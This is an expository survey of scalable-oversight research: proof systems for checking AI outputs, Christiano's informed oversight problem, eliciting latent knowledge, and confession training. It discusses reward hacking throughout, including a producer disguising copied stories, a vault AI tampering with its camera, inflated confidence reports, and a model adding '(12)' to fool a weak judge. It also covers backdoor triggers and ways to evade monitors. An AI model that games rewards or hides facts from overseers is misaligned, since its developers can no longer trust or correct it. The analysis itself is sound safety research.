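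Neyman (2025) turns this into a precise conjecture in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The conjecture is about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. These circuits turn 3n bits into 3n bits and are reversible, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros.

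For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles them thoroughly, each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The probability that none do is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has no such inputs, because it turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. For n = 100, a verifier could not test all 2²⁰⁰ relevant inputs, but this explanation would still fit in one line.

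The conjecture states that a polynomial-time verifier exists that takes a circuit and a hint and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some hint of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no hint does.

If the verifier had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Allowing it to accept some circuits that lack the property makes the conjecture much weaker and, in Neyman's view, plausible, but an accepted hint then doesn't prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. On average, one scrambled pattern will end in n zeros by chance, so the circuit has about a 37% chance of having the property. The verifier has to accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, and with no further structure to distinguish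 them, it will accept the others as well.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to explain why trained neural networks perform so much better than random ones. It does not require people to understand the explanations, since a program could use them to detect unusual behaviour. It suspects that its computational no-coincidence conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with one extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. According to its *Competing with sampling*, the center has since adopted the more concrete goal of understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running the network on random inputs.

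### Interactive proofs

A verifier that can ask questions can check some claims that have no known short witness. Suppose the producer claims that, given two diagrams of dots joined by lines, no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. If the diagrams did match, the rearrangement would be a witness, but there is no obvious witness that they don't match.

The verifier can check whether the diagrams are different by secretly picking one at random, shuffling its dots and asking the producer which one the shuffled copy came from. If the diagrams are different, a producer with enough computing power can always answer correctly. If they are the same, the shuffled copy is equally likely to have come from either, so the producer can only guess. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

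An interactive proof needs completeness, which means that an honest producer can convince the verifier of a true claim, and soundness, which means that the verifier accepts a false claim only with small probability, whatever the producer does. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, credits the idea to his own work with Shafi Goldwasser and Charles Rackoff and, independently, to László Babai and Shlomo Moran.

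A theorem from the early 1990s established that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof. This includes every problem in coNP, so a producer could convince the host that no three-table seating plan exists. However, producing the proof may take far more computation than finding the answer did. Micali remarks that a few months of work might convince someone that a mathematical statement is true, but a lifetime might not be enough to find an explanation that a verifier with a limited attention span could follow.

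### Short certificates for long computations

Micali wanted producing a proof to take about as much work as solving the problem, and the verifier's work to grow only as a power of the logarithm of the producer's work, apart from a small fixed amount. If the power were 2, going from a computation of 10¹² steps to one of 10²⁴ would only quadruple the verifier's work.

*Verifying computations without reexecuting them* (Walfish and Blumberg, 2015) describes how a weak verifier can check a computation without repeating it. The producer runs the computation and keeps a transcript of every intermediate value. Checking the whole transcript would take as long as repeating the computation, and checking a few random steps could easily miss a single false one. The producer therefore encodes the transcript as a longer string, a large part of which changes if even one step is false, so the verifier needs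 to look at only a few random places. With the best encodings, reading three bits is enough for a useful test, and repeating the test reduces the chance of error.

The encoded string is too long to send, and if the verifier asked for only certain entries, a dishonest producer could make up answers to fit the questions. One solution is for the producer to commit to the string first with a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The producer hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the verifier. To reveal one entry out of a million, it sends the entry with about 20 intermediate fingerprints, and the verifier recomputes the final fingerprint and checks that it matches the one it received.

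In this system, false claims may have certificates that the verifier would accept, but finding them is supposed to be computationally infeasible. Micali calls such proofs computationally sound. They assume a limit on what the producer can compute, and a producer with a secret method of attacking the hash function could forge them. Guan and colleagues cite the cryptographic results that AI systems found in 2026 as a reason not to rely on such assumptions for supervising AI. The guarantee of an interactive proof with statistical soundness holds even if the producer has unlimited computing power.

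These methods were impractical for decades. Walfish and Blumberg write that generating and checking the original proofs would have taken thousands of years, and that refinements had made some systems about a trillion times faster. Flock, a recent system that Guan and colleagues tested, took about 20 seconds on one processor core to prove the results of roughly a million hash computations.

### Being convinced without learning how

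Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff also proposed a definition of knowledge for verifiers with limited computing power. A message conveys knowledge only if it enables its receiver to compute something that the receiver could not have computed efficiently before. This differs from Shannon's measure in both directions:

| Message | Shannon information | Knowledge for a polynomial-time verifier |
|---|---|---|
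| 1,000 new coin tosses | 1,000 bits | None, since the verifier could toss its own coins |
| The factors of a 2,048-bit number that the verifier has | 0 bits | The factors, if factoring is infeasible |

A zero-knowledge proof is an interactive proof that convinces the verifier that a claim is true and conveys no other knowledge. In 1986, Micali, Oded Goldreich and Avi Wigderson devised one for the three-table problem. The producer has a seating plan and wants to convince the host that it exists, without revealing it. In each round, the producer renumbers the tables at random, writes each guest's table on a slip of paper and seals the slips in envelopes marked with the guests' names. The host picks one pair of guests who refuse to sit together, opens their two envelopes and checks that the numbers differ.

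If no valid plan exists, the envelopes for at least one quarrelling pair must contain the same table number or something that is not a table number. With 1,000 pairs on the list, the host has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding such a pair in each round. After about 14,000 rounds, the chance of never finding one is below one in a million. Over a network, cryptographic commitments replace the envelopes.

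The host learns nothing about who sits where, because each round reveals only two different random numbers, and the renumbering prevents the host from combining the rounds. The host could have made the same record alone by choosing the pair first and then putting two different numbers in their envelopes, so a recording would not convince anyone else. The host is convinced because the producer had to seal the envelopes before knowing which pair the host would choose.

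At the end, the host is almost certain that a seating plan exists, but is no closer to finding one. The host has learned a fact that is hard to compute, but not the information the producer used to derive it. A verifier needs more than a convincing proof to learn why an output is correct or to use the reasoning for something else.

### Proofs about computations that consult people

The methods for checking long computations require a full description of the computation, but tasks for AI systems often include steps that nobody can fully describe. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give the example of a model that writes a long legal contract, where the correctness of each passage depends on human judgment. They represent the human as an oracle. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees hold for every oracle.

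The theorem that gives interactive proofs for every problem solvable with polynomial memory does not relativize. Its proof replaces logical operations with arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and then evaluates the resulting formula at numbers other than 0 and 1. This evaluation isn't possible for human judgments, such as whether a contract clause is fair, because a person can't judge a clause when one of the bits encoding it is replaced with a 7.

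No other method can work for every computation either. Suppose the output is the parity of a million yes-or-no judgments. A dishonest producer can reverse the result by changing one judgment. A verifier who checks 1,000 judgments at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the change, and would need to check 950,000 for a 95% chance. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that not all computations have efficient relativizing proofs, for essentially this reason. Protocols with two competing producers do relativize, but they assume that one of them is truthful.

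Chen and colleagues keep a single producer and restrict the computations to robust ones, whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. If the producer reports a false output of a robust computation, more than that fraction of its claimed answers must be wrong, so random checks are likely to find one. When a share ε of the answers is wrong, t random checks all miss with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ. For ε = 5%, 59 checks are enough to find a wrong answer with 95% probability, however many answers there are in total.

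| Share of answers that must be wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of catching an error | Checks to miss less than once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 39 |
| 5% | 59 | 270 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13,809 |

The verifier must also check that the producer asked the oracle the right questions. This is difficult when later questions depend on earlier answers, because an early false answer can change what the producer asks next. In one protocol, the producer first sends checksums that tie it to its lists of questions and answers, and the verifier then works back through the questions level by level. The number of oracle queries grows with the number of levels, but a version that is only computationally sound avoids this growth.

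Chen and colleagues also give a protocol for oracles that a low-degree polynomial can represent, such as a suitably encoded database. The protocol needs only one oracle query and does not require the computation to be robust. Human judgment has no known representation of this kind.

For human judgment, the approach depends on whether useful tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues argue that they should be, because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every answer being right would not mean much. They suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

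Redundancy of this kind does not help if one flaw decides the result. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and is acceptable only if all of them are fair. The producer can hide one unfair clause by changing one answer in 1,000. If nine people judge each clause, the producer has to change five answers out of 9,000, so the share of changed answers falls from 0.1% to about 0.06%. The verifier would then need almost 5,400 checks for a 95% chance of catching the lie. A question such as whether most clauses are clearly written is much easier to make robust than one such as whether any clause is harmful.

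The guarantee is also relative to the oracle. If the people who answer the questions share a misconception, even a flawless proof establishes only what follows from their mistaken answers.

### Rewinding the producer

Guan and colleagues reduce the resources needed for robust computations by using an AI developer's control over the machine on which the producer runs. The verifier can save the model's state, ask it a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. The restored model has no record of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to the first.

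Rewinding the producer takes the place of the sealed fingerprints. The producer computes its long encoded transcript but does not send it. To read each position in the transcript, the verifier rewinds the producer to the moment when the transcript was fixed and requests that position. Because each answer depends only on the saved state and the position, the answers behave like entries in a string that the producer wrote in advance.

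The protocol needs no cryptography and is statistically sound. After the verifier reads the description of the computation once, its work depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, but barely on the size of the computation. In the statistically sound protocols of Chen and colleagues, the verifier's work grows with the size and depth of the computation. The producer's work is roughly proportional to the work of the computation. When Guan and colleagues converted Flock to use rewinding instead of hashing, its producer ran about twice as fast. Part of the gain came from a lower security margin. A producer that answers a verifier's questions gets only one attempt, while one that builds a certificate alone can retry in private until an attempt succeeds.

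To measure how much work the verifier saved, Guan and colleagues used images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that was given six pixels of an image at a time and identified the digit correctly in 59% of these views. The computation queried the classifier on up to 2²⁶ (about 67 million) random views and output whether most of them supported a given digit. Making the result false would have required changing roughly 31% of the answers.

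The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, whether the computation used 256 views or 67 million. Its chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. For the largest computations, verification took about an eighth as long as running the computation directly. Below about seven million views, verification was slower than direct computation, because each oracle query was only a table look-up. If each query took a person ten minutes, 76 queries would take less than 13 hours, and 67 million would take almost 1,300 years. The producer took about 60 times as long as direct computation.

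The experiment favoured the method in some ways. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images for which the result was robust, and they did not count the resources needed to save and restore the producer, although for a large model each restoration means copying its state. Soundness also fails if the producer can store information somewhere that the verifier does not rewind, such as an outside server.

Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that a verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a producer, by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the computation does more with the answers, such as using earlier ones to choose later questions, but they have not yet tested it on such a case.

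## The informed oversight problem

A proof system can show a verifier that a producer carried out a computation correctly, but AI developers often need a reward for each output that teaches the AI system to produce better ones. If the reward leaves out a fact that can be derived from the output, training can teach the system to exploit the omission. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem.

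### Why a smarter verifier seems to be enough

In Christiano's set-up, the producer receives an input x and returns an output y. The verifier, which he calls the overseer, sees both and gives a reward. Nobody can directly observe the output's true value, U(x, y), so the reward is the verifier's estimate of it. Training repeats this for many inputs and adjusts the producer towards outputs that get higher rewards. The problem is to design a verifier whose rewards lead the producer to do as well at U as its abilities allow.

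If the verifier is smarter than the producer, there is a simple argument that this will work:

1. Training makes the producer choose the output for which it expects the highest reward.
2. The reward is the verifier's honest best estimate of U(x, y).
3. Because the verifier is smarter, the producer cannot predict the errors in that estimate.
4. The producer therefore expects the highest reward from the output that it expects to be most valuable, and chooses that one.

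Step 1 is an idealisation, because training in practice finds only approximately the best behaviour. Step 2 requires a verifier that is smarter than the producer and on the developers' side. Christiano hoped to build such a verifier by iterated amplification, in which a person works with many copies of the current AI system to supervise the next one.

The flaw is in step 3. Jessica Taylor, in Arbital's *Informed oversight*, describes the property it needs as an estimate that is "efficient" relative to the producer. Write P for everything the producer has noticed about the output and V for everything the verifier has noticed. The reward is then E[U | V], the verifier's expectation of U. If V includes everything in P, a standard rule of probability gives

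E[E[U | V] | P] = E[U | P].

The left side is the reward the producer expects, and the right side is the value it expects. The two sides are equal, as step 4 requires. If P contains a fact that V lacks, they can differ, and the producer can get more reward by choosing an output it knows is worse.

A verifier can be better than the producer at every general skill and still lack a fact in P. While producing y, the producer does particular calculations and notices particular things. The verifier could do any one of those calculations, but it doesn't know which ones to try.

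### The copied story

Christiano's example is an AI system that learns to create original work, such as stories. Suppose it has access to a library of ten million books. It can write its own story, or it can take a book that few people have read, change the names and setting, reword every sentence and submit the result.

The producer can copy any book in the library, and a verifier that suspects copying has to find out which one. Searching for identical phrases won't help because the producer has reworded them. If the verifier can compare the story with ten books an hour, checking all ten million books will take a million hours, or about 114 years. A verifier a hundred times faster would still need more than a year for each story. Given the title and a page number, either verifier could confirm the copying in minutes.

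Suppose an original story by this producer is worth 80 points. A copied one reads as if it were worth 95, but is actually worth −100 because the publisher could be sued. If the verifier thinks that one in ten such stories is copied, its best estimates are

0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62 for the original story and

0.9 × 95 − 0.1 × 100 = 75.5 for the copied one.

Both estimates are reasonable given what the verifier knows, but they teach the producer to copy. If the verifier learns that copying has become common and raises the probability it assigns to copying to one half, the estimates fall to −10 for honest work and −2.5 for copying. Copying still gets the higher reward, and the reward for honest work is now negative.

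### A million queries to be honest and one to cheat

Christiano also described the problem in terms of an oracle, which makes it possible to count the costs. In the following version, the input x is 20 bits long, and the oracle answers two types of query:

- A test query takes any 200-bit string y and returns 20 bits that look random. The producer's task is to find a y for which the test returns x.
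- A shortcut query takes x and any 160-bit string z, and returns a y that passes the test.

An output is valuable if it passes the test and no shortcut leads to it. A shortcut corresponds to copying a book, and z to its title.

| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Find a y that passes, by honest search | about 1,000,000 |
| Get a y that passes, by cheating | 1 |
| Check that y passes the test | 1 |
| Find z from y alone | up to 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ |
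| Confirm the cheating once somebody has revealed z | 1 |

An honest search takes about a million queries because each string has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing. A verifier that can make a thousand times as many queries could try about a billion values of z, but its chance of finding the right one would be roughly 1 in 10³⁹. Although it is far more powerful than the producer, it can't distinguish an honest output from one produced by cheating.

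Statistics about typical outputs would mislead this verifier. For a given x, about 2¹⁸⁰ strings pass the test and at most 2¹⁶⁰ of them come from shortcuts, which is fewer than one in a million. But a producer that wants to avoid making a million queries will submit one of the shortcut strings every time.

### Whether the proof favours the producer

Taylor gives four more cases in which the producer has decisive information that the verifier lacks the compute to work out. Two involve a one-way function such as SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output.

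In one case, the producer fills in part of a Sudoku that has many solutions, and the output is good if at least one full solution contains it. The verifier can't establish this just by checking for repeated numbers. In a 4-by-4 puzzle, for example, every row, column and 2-by-2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. If the producer enters 1 and 2 at the start of the top row and 3 in the third cell of the second row, no number is repeated, but the top row still needs a 3, and both of its empty cells are in a block that already has one. On a large grid, such conflicts can be very hard to see. The verifier could solve the puzzle itself, but its solution would probably differ from the one the producer had in mind.

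In another case, the producer has to draw a picture of a cat that contains no hidden message. A message concealed in tiny variations of colour could be invisible to anyone who doesn't know how to read it.

| Output | When it is good | Short proof that it is good | Short proof that it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a Sudoku | Some full solution contains it | The full solution | Not in general |
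| A 256-bit string | It is the hash of 111 followed by some string x | x | None known |
| A picture of a cat | It contains no hidden message | None known | The message and the method for reading it |
| A 256-bit string | It is not the hash of 111 followed by any short string x | None known | x |

Christiano distinguished two cases in a comment on Arbital. If a good output has a short proof that it is good, the verifier can announce that it will give no reward without one, which gives the producer a reason to supply it. If there are short proofs only that bad outputs are bad, this rule would deny rewards to good outputs as well, and a producer that had hidden a message in its output would lose its reward by revealing it. Christiano expected realistic tasks to involve many arguments for and against an output, so the difficulty is obtaining the arguments against it.

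Plagiarism and the oracle model are the same kind of case as the cat picture. The title of the source is enough to prove that the producer copied a story, but no proof that short can show that the story wasn't copied from any of ten million books.

Taylor considers making the producer choose its output in a provably random way, which would solve the last case in the table. For instance, after the producer sends a string, the verifier could flip each bit with probability one half. The result is random whatever the producer sent, so it is almost certainly not the hash of anything short. But this would turn a picture of a cat into noise. Taylor also considers letting the verifier watch the producer's thought processes. The verifier would then have all the producer's information, but it would need to understand how the producer's mind works.

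### The general argument for oversight schemes

These examples suggest an argument for schemes in which somebody else supplies what the verifier cannot extract. It has five premises:

1. The output, with whatever else the verifier has, fixes a fact that matters.
2. The verifier cannot afford to extract that fact.
3. The producer or another system has the fact, or can get it cheaply.
4. Somebody can put the fact in a form that is cheap to check.
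5. The verifier can get somebody to supply it.

If all five premises hold, the verifier can give nearly the same rewards as one with unlimited computing power, using a small fraction of the computation. In the case of the copied story, the library and the story determine whether the producer copied, the search would take 114 years, the producer picked the book, and a title and page number are easy to check. Only premise 5 is in doubt, because the producer has no reason to confess. In general, premise 4 requires something like a witness, and premise 5 depends on how the verifier rewards explanations.

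### Facts that the output does not fix

Premise 1 fails when the decisive fact is missing from the output, rather than present but hard to extract. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a plan of action and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people.

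People can follow simple plans, but not plans that combine hundreds of movements by the vault's machinery. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look the same as if the diamond were safe, so no amount of computation on the video alone could reveal the theft. Christiano and colleagues considered adding more cameras but didn't want to rely on this, because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera.

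They argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, since otherwise it could not predict what the camera would show afterwards. This matters for premise 1 because the developers have the predictor as well as the video, so they can rerun the predictor and inspect every number it calculates. If those numbers represent the tampering, the fact that it occurred is derivable after all, although extracting it might require understanding a very large neural network.

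If the verifier also has access to the producer's internal workings, premise 1 is true in many more cases, but the verifier gains the ability to derive the producer's view of the world, which can be mistaken. If the predictor wrongly concluded that the diamond was safe, a verifier that read its calculations perfectly would repeat the mistake. The informed oversight problem is narrower than finding out the truth, because it only requires the verifier to have the facts that the producer could use against it.

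### Can the verifier manage without the costly fact?

William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a way for the verifier to manage with a very small chance of finding the fact. He follows the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's principle that a punishment should be larger the less certain it is. Suppose the verifier compares each story with one book chosen at random from the ten million. It will catch a copied story one time in ten million. An uncaught copy earns 75.5 points, so a penalty of more than 755 million points makes the expected reward for copying negative.

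This works in theory if the producer knows about the penalty and accounts for it. A producer that learns by trial and error could submit millions of copied stories before the verifier caught one, and would learn to copy in the meantime. The method also needs an extremely low rate of false alarms. If the verifier wrongly flagged one original story in ten million, an original story would lose 75.5 points on average, more than the 62 it earns. In the oracle model, where a single guess at z has a 1 in 2¹⁶⁰ chance of being right, the penalty would have to be astronomically large.

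Wei Dai, a computer engineer, questioned whether the verifier needed facts that took a lot of computation to extract. He suggested that the verifier could instead give low rewards to any action it didn't understand. This would limit the producer to actions the verifier understood, but amplification could raise that limit later.

One of Christiano's two replies was about competition. Some actions have good results for reasons that are very hard to discover, and developers whose verifier rejected all such actions would train a less useful system than less careful developers would. By the time amplification had made those reasons clear, the system would be capable of more sophisticated actions whose reasons were even harder to discover.

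His other reply was that a verifier only partly understands any real action, because it foresees only some of the action's many consequences. A stream of bits crossing a network can look innocuous and still carry an attack. This reply is stronger because it also applies to a developer who would accept a less capable system. That developer can reject any action that looks confusing, but an action chosen to look ordinary will still get through.

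Wei Dai also asked why the verifier could not judge actions by their results. Christiano answered with the example of a system that protects a computer network and earns a reward whenever no attack seems to have occurred. The system can earn that reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the means of detecting them. If the verifier accepts a good result as a reason to approve an action, its judgment still depends on why the result looks good, and the system may have that information when the verifier does not.

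Wei Dai also suggested that the verifier's real disadvantage might be a lack of memory. The producer learns from millions of past cases during training, while the verifier judges each new output without having learned from earlier ones. Giving the verifier access to the training data might remove this disadvantage. Christiano agreed that this was a reason to think the problem could be solved, but said there was no guarantee that the verifier would use the data as effectively as the producer had.

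Wei Dai then wrote that he understood the problem a little better but still found it less clear than some others in the field, partly because it lacked a clear motivating example. In the same comment, he asked whether the verifier could imagine that it had thought of the action itself and decide how much it would approve. It would sometimes approve a harmful action, but it would make the same mistakes if it were acting alone. Christiano answered that someone who works out a sophisticated plan normally understands why it works, except when the plan came from a lucky guess or a very powerful search. A verifier that is only given the plan may lack that understanding.

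The original argument assumed a verifier smarter than the producer, which may become harder to arrange. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, observe that human feedback becomes less reliable as AI systems become more capable. They propose interpreting the feedback using a model of what the human evaluator believes about the system's behaviour. For example, if an evaluator believes a story is original, a high rating is evidence that they value original stories like it, not that they approve of copying. This can prevent a developer from drawing the wrong lesson from the rating, but somebody still has to find out whether the story was copied.

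### Requiring the verifier to know everything the producer knows

In 2019 Christiano proposed a stricter requirement, which he called universality. The verifier should be at least as well informed as the producer on every subject. V would then include everything in P, so the argument for a smarter verifier would hold, and Premise 2 would be false for any fact the producer had noticed.

To make the problem precise, Christiano needed a way to say what a program believes. If the program answers questions, one can ask it. Otherwise one has to infer its beliefs from its behaviour. For example, if a program prints 1 when given the number 113,327 and would have printed 0 if the number had not been prime, one could say that it knows 113,327 is prime. Christiano required the verifier to match the beliefs that any reasonable method of inference would assign, without choosing a particular method. A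 method is unreasonable if it does the hard thinking itself. A program that answers "yes" to everything does not believe Fermat's Last Theorem, even though it answers "yes" when asked whether the theorem is true.

It would be too much to require the verifier to be more accurate than the producer on every question, because learning something true can make an estimate worse. Twenty divisions raised the estimated chance that 8,051 is prime from 11% to 92%, although it isn't prime. Christiano therefore defined being better informed from the point of view of an observer, such as the developer. The verifier's beliefs "epistemically dominate" the producer's if, for every quantity X,

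E[X | I] = E[Eᵥ[X] | I],

where E is the observer's expectation, Eᵥ is the verifier's, and I is (roughly) any information about what the verifier and the producer believe.

Suppose the observer learns that the verifier assigns a 5% probability to a story being copied, while the producer's behaviour suggests a belief of 90%. If the verifier dominates the producer, the observer should still assign 5%, because the verifier's estimate already accounts for whatever led the producer to 90%.

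Suppose the verifier rewards each action with the value it expects the action to have, and the producer chooses action a over action b because a gets a higher reward. Then the verifier expects a to be better, and so does the observer, who trusts the verifier's beliefs over the producer's. This argument still assumes that the producer chooses whichever action gets the highest reward, which training might not achieve, especially in situations unlike those it covered.

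No single verifier can dominate every program, since a more complex program could always have more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the verifier's power grow with the producer's, ideally so that the verifier is always only slightly more powerful than the producer. In the practical version, the verifier may also use the producer's internal calculations and training history as a hint.

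The hardest producers to dominate are programs that a search has selected because they work. Suppose a search tries billions of programs, keeps the one that best predicts past data, and uses it to answer new questions. If that program reasons from a few axioms, the verifier can check that the axioms explain the data and then follow the same reasoning. If it simulates a room atom by atom, it contains information about the people in the room, but the verifier has to work out which atoms make up a person. Christiano hoped that finding such translations from the program's terms into human ones would not be much harder than finding the program in the first place. If a program uses methods unlike any human reasoning, there may be no understandable argument that it works, and the verifier would have to infer from its record that it does.

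Wei Dai doubted that a good record was enough. Compare two hypotheses about a method: H₁, that its statements are true, and H₂, that they are true only when the verifier can check them. Both predict the same successes in every case that the verifier checks, so by Bayes' theorem

P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = P(H₁) / P(H₂).

The record does not change the odds between H₁ and H₂, however long it is. Wei Dai thought that H₂ could keep a probability of almost 50%, which seemed unsafe for a scheme that would rely on such judgments many times. Even if each method had only a 1% chance of failing undetected, a scheme that relied on a hundred independent methods would have a 63% chance of including at least one that did.

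Christiano questioned the 50% figure because H₁ may start out much more probable than H₂. He also argued that errors in unchecked cases would probably not be catastrophic unless the method was selecting its statements to gain trust and later exploit it. He agreed that in that case the output alone would not show this, and the verifier would have to know about it from another source.

The verifier does not have to understand everything about how the producer works. Christiano's example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running the calculation is much easier than choosing a good line by hand, but the result probably contains no knowledge that a careful person with the data would lack. It is hard to say in general what a program knows. Another researcher objected that deducing a program's beliefs from its behaviour, like deducing its preferences, requires first assuming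 how rational the program is. Christiano called his definition preliminary and did not expect any of the practical verifiers he listed to meet it without additional mechanisms.

### Does anyone have the fact?

Premise 3 is easy to accept for the copied story because the producer picked the book. But a producer could also reproduce a book from its training data without any internal record of where the text came from. Training may even favour this. If stories that resemble forgotten classics earn high rewards, training will strengthen whatever produces them, whether or not the producer has a record of the resemblance.

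In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger considers a system that plans to deceive its developers, and a table that lists the system's response to every possible input. A second system that looks up its answers in the table behaves identically but does no planning, so inspecting its internal workings would reveal no deceptive thoughts. Hubinger argues that training could similarly produce a system that has the results of a harmful search built into it but does no searching itself.

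Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate because it has few beliefs, and that the verifier should instead aim to dominate the process that produced the table. This preserves premise 3 by locating the fact in the training process rather than in the finished system. It also makes the fact harder to extract, because the verifier now has to understand both the system and the long history of changes to it.

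Suppose a program behaves well unless its input includes the factors of a certain 2,048-bit number. The most convincing proof of the danger would be an input that triggers the bad behaviour, but neither the program nor its developers can produce one without factoring the number. Christiano suggested letting testers describe an input instead of supplying it, for example "a situation in which the program sees the correct factors". The verifier would then need a way to work out how the program would respond to a description.

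A second system is not always a good substitute for the producer. In the oracle model, a copy of the producer that makes the same random choices will find the same z and can reveal it, but a copy that makes different choices is no more likely to find z than the verifier. An independent critic is more promising for a copied story, because another system trained on the same books might recognise the source.

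Even when the producer has the fact, asking may not reveal it. Christiano and colleagues consider adding a "reporter" to the vault's predictor, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on simple cases in which people can follow everything that happens and are sure of the right answers, hoping it will then answer honestly in cases that people cannot follow.

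Two reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the predictor's information about the diamond into words. The other predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer. In the simple cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answer. If a complicated plan replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second answers that it is still there. The training data contain no such cases, because people could not have labelled them correctly, so the developers cannot tell from the rewards which reporter they have trained.

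## Asking for explanations and critiques

Training a reporter to answer questions is one way to get facts out of a producer. A simpler way is to reward the producer for volunteering them. Christiano considered this for the informed oversight problem. The producer submits an output with an explanation, and receives

reward = score + λ × informativeness,

where the score is the verifier's rating of the output after reading the explanation, and λ (lambda) sets the price of information.

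### Why no value of λ works

Suppose the output is a story. The verifier starts from a score of 1 and deducts 0.1 for each borrowed passage that the producer discloses, but cannot find the others. If the producer discloses k borrowings and the explanation's informativeness is k, the total reward is

(1 − 0.1k) + λk = 1 + (λ − 0.1)k.

| λ | Reward for disclosing 0 | Reward for disclosing 5 | Reward for disclosing 10 |
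|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

If λ is below 0.1, the producer does best to disclose nothing, and it can then borrow freely. If λ is above 0.1, the reward for each disclosure exceeds the deduction, so the producer borrows as much as it can to have more to disclose. At exactly 0.1, it has no reason to hide or avoid borrowings. Real faults also differ in seriousness, so a single λ could not match the deduction for each one.

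Saunders makes the general objection in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that when an explanation would lower the score, the producer will tend either to withhold it or to choose actions that are easy to explain but not necessarily good.

A similar conflict arises when a producer reports how confident it is. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a producer that loses reward for inaccurate reports but gains if its report wins approval. Suppose the developer wants to approve actions with at least a 60% chance of success. The producer's penalty is the squared difference between its reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reporting r when it believes the chance is p raises its average penalty by (p − r)². Approval is worth 0.04 to it.

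If the developer approves every report of 60% or more, a producer that believes the chance is 45% will report 60%, because the penalty for exaggerating is 0.15² = 0.0225, less than the 0.04 it gains from approval. If the developer raises the bar to 80%, a producer that believes 60% breaks even by exaggerating, because 0.2² = 0.04, and a producer that believes anything lower loses by it. With the higher bar, the developer therefore approves exactly the right actions, even though a producer that believes 70% still reports 80%.

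This repair requires the developer to know what approval is worth to the producer and to eventually see whether the action succeeded. In the informed oversight problem, nobody observes the output's true value, so the developer can't penalise inaccurate reports this way.

### Rewarding honesty separately

The conflict over λ arises because both rewards are added into one total. A developer can instead reward the explanation and the output separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's version. After answering a request, a model writes a "confession" that lists what a good answer required and assesses whether its answer complied. The confession's reward depends only on honesty, and what the model confesses doesn't change the answer's reward.

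The judge of the confessions can make mistakes too, but Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When the model then writes its confession, a lie might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but an honest confession can show exactly how the fake works. Honesty earns more reward on average if the judge accepts such a confession more than half the time.

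The researchers tested this with a deliberately weak judge. The tasks required sentences of set lengths, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that weren't 12 words long, and the judge got worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The judge had the complete text and could have found the errors by counting, so the confessions gave it information that was already in the text but hard to extract.

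A confession reveals cheating but does not discourage it. Copying the story would still earn 75.5 points, compared with 62 for original work. If the developer deducted points when the model confessed, the highest-scoring answers would be those with faults the model does not confess, and training would favour them.

Barak and colleagues also found that the model confessed less reliably when it had misunderstood a task than when it had cheated on purpose. They add that a model might answer the developer's questions honestly without mentioning a problem nobody asked about.

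### Letting a second model read the producer's calculations

A developer could avoid relying on the producer's honesty by training a second model to read the producer's internal calculations. But these may be hard to interpret, even for a model more capable than the producer.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared several readers of one target model, Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each reader to describe what kinds of input activate a given pattern inside the target, such as the names of cities. They compared these descriptions with reference descriptions, and measured how well descriptions of the target's full internal states predicted its activity on new text.

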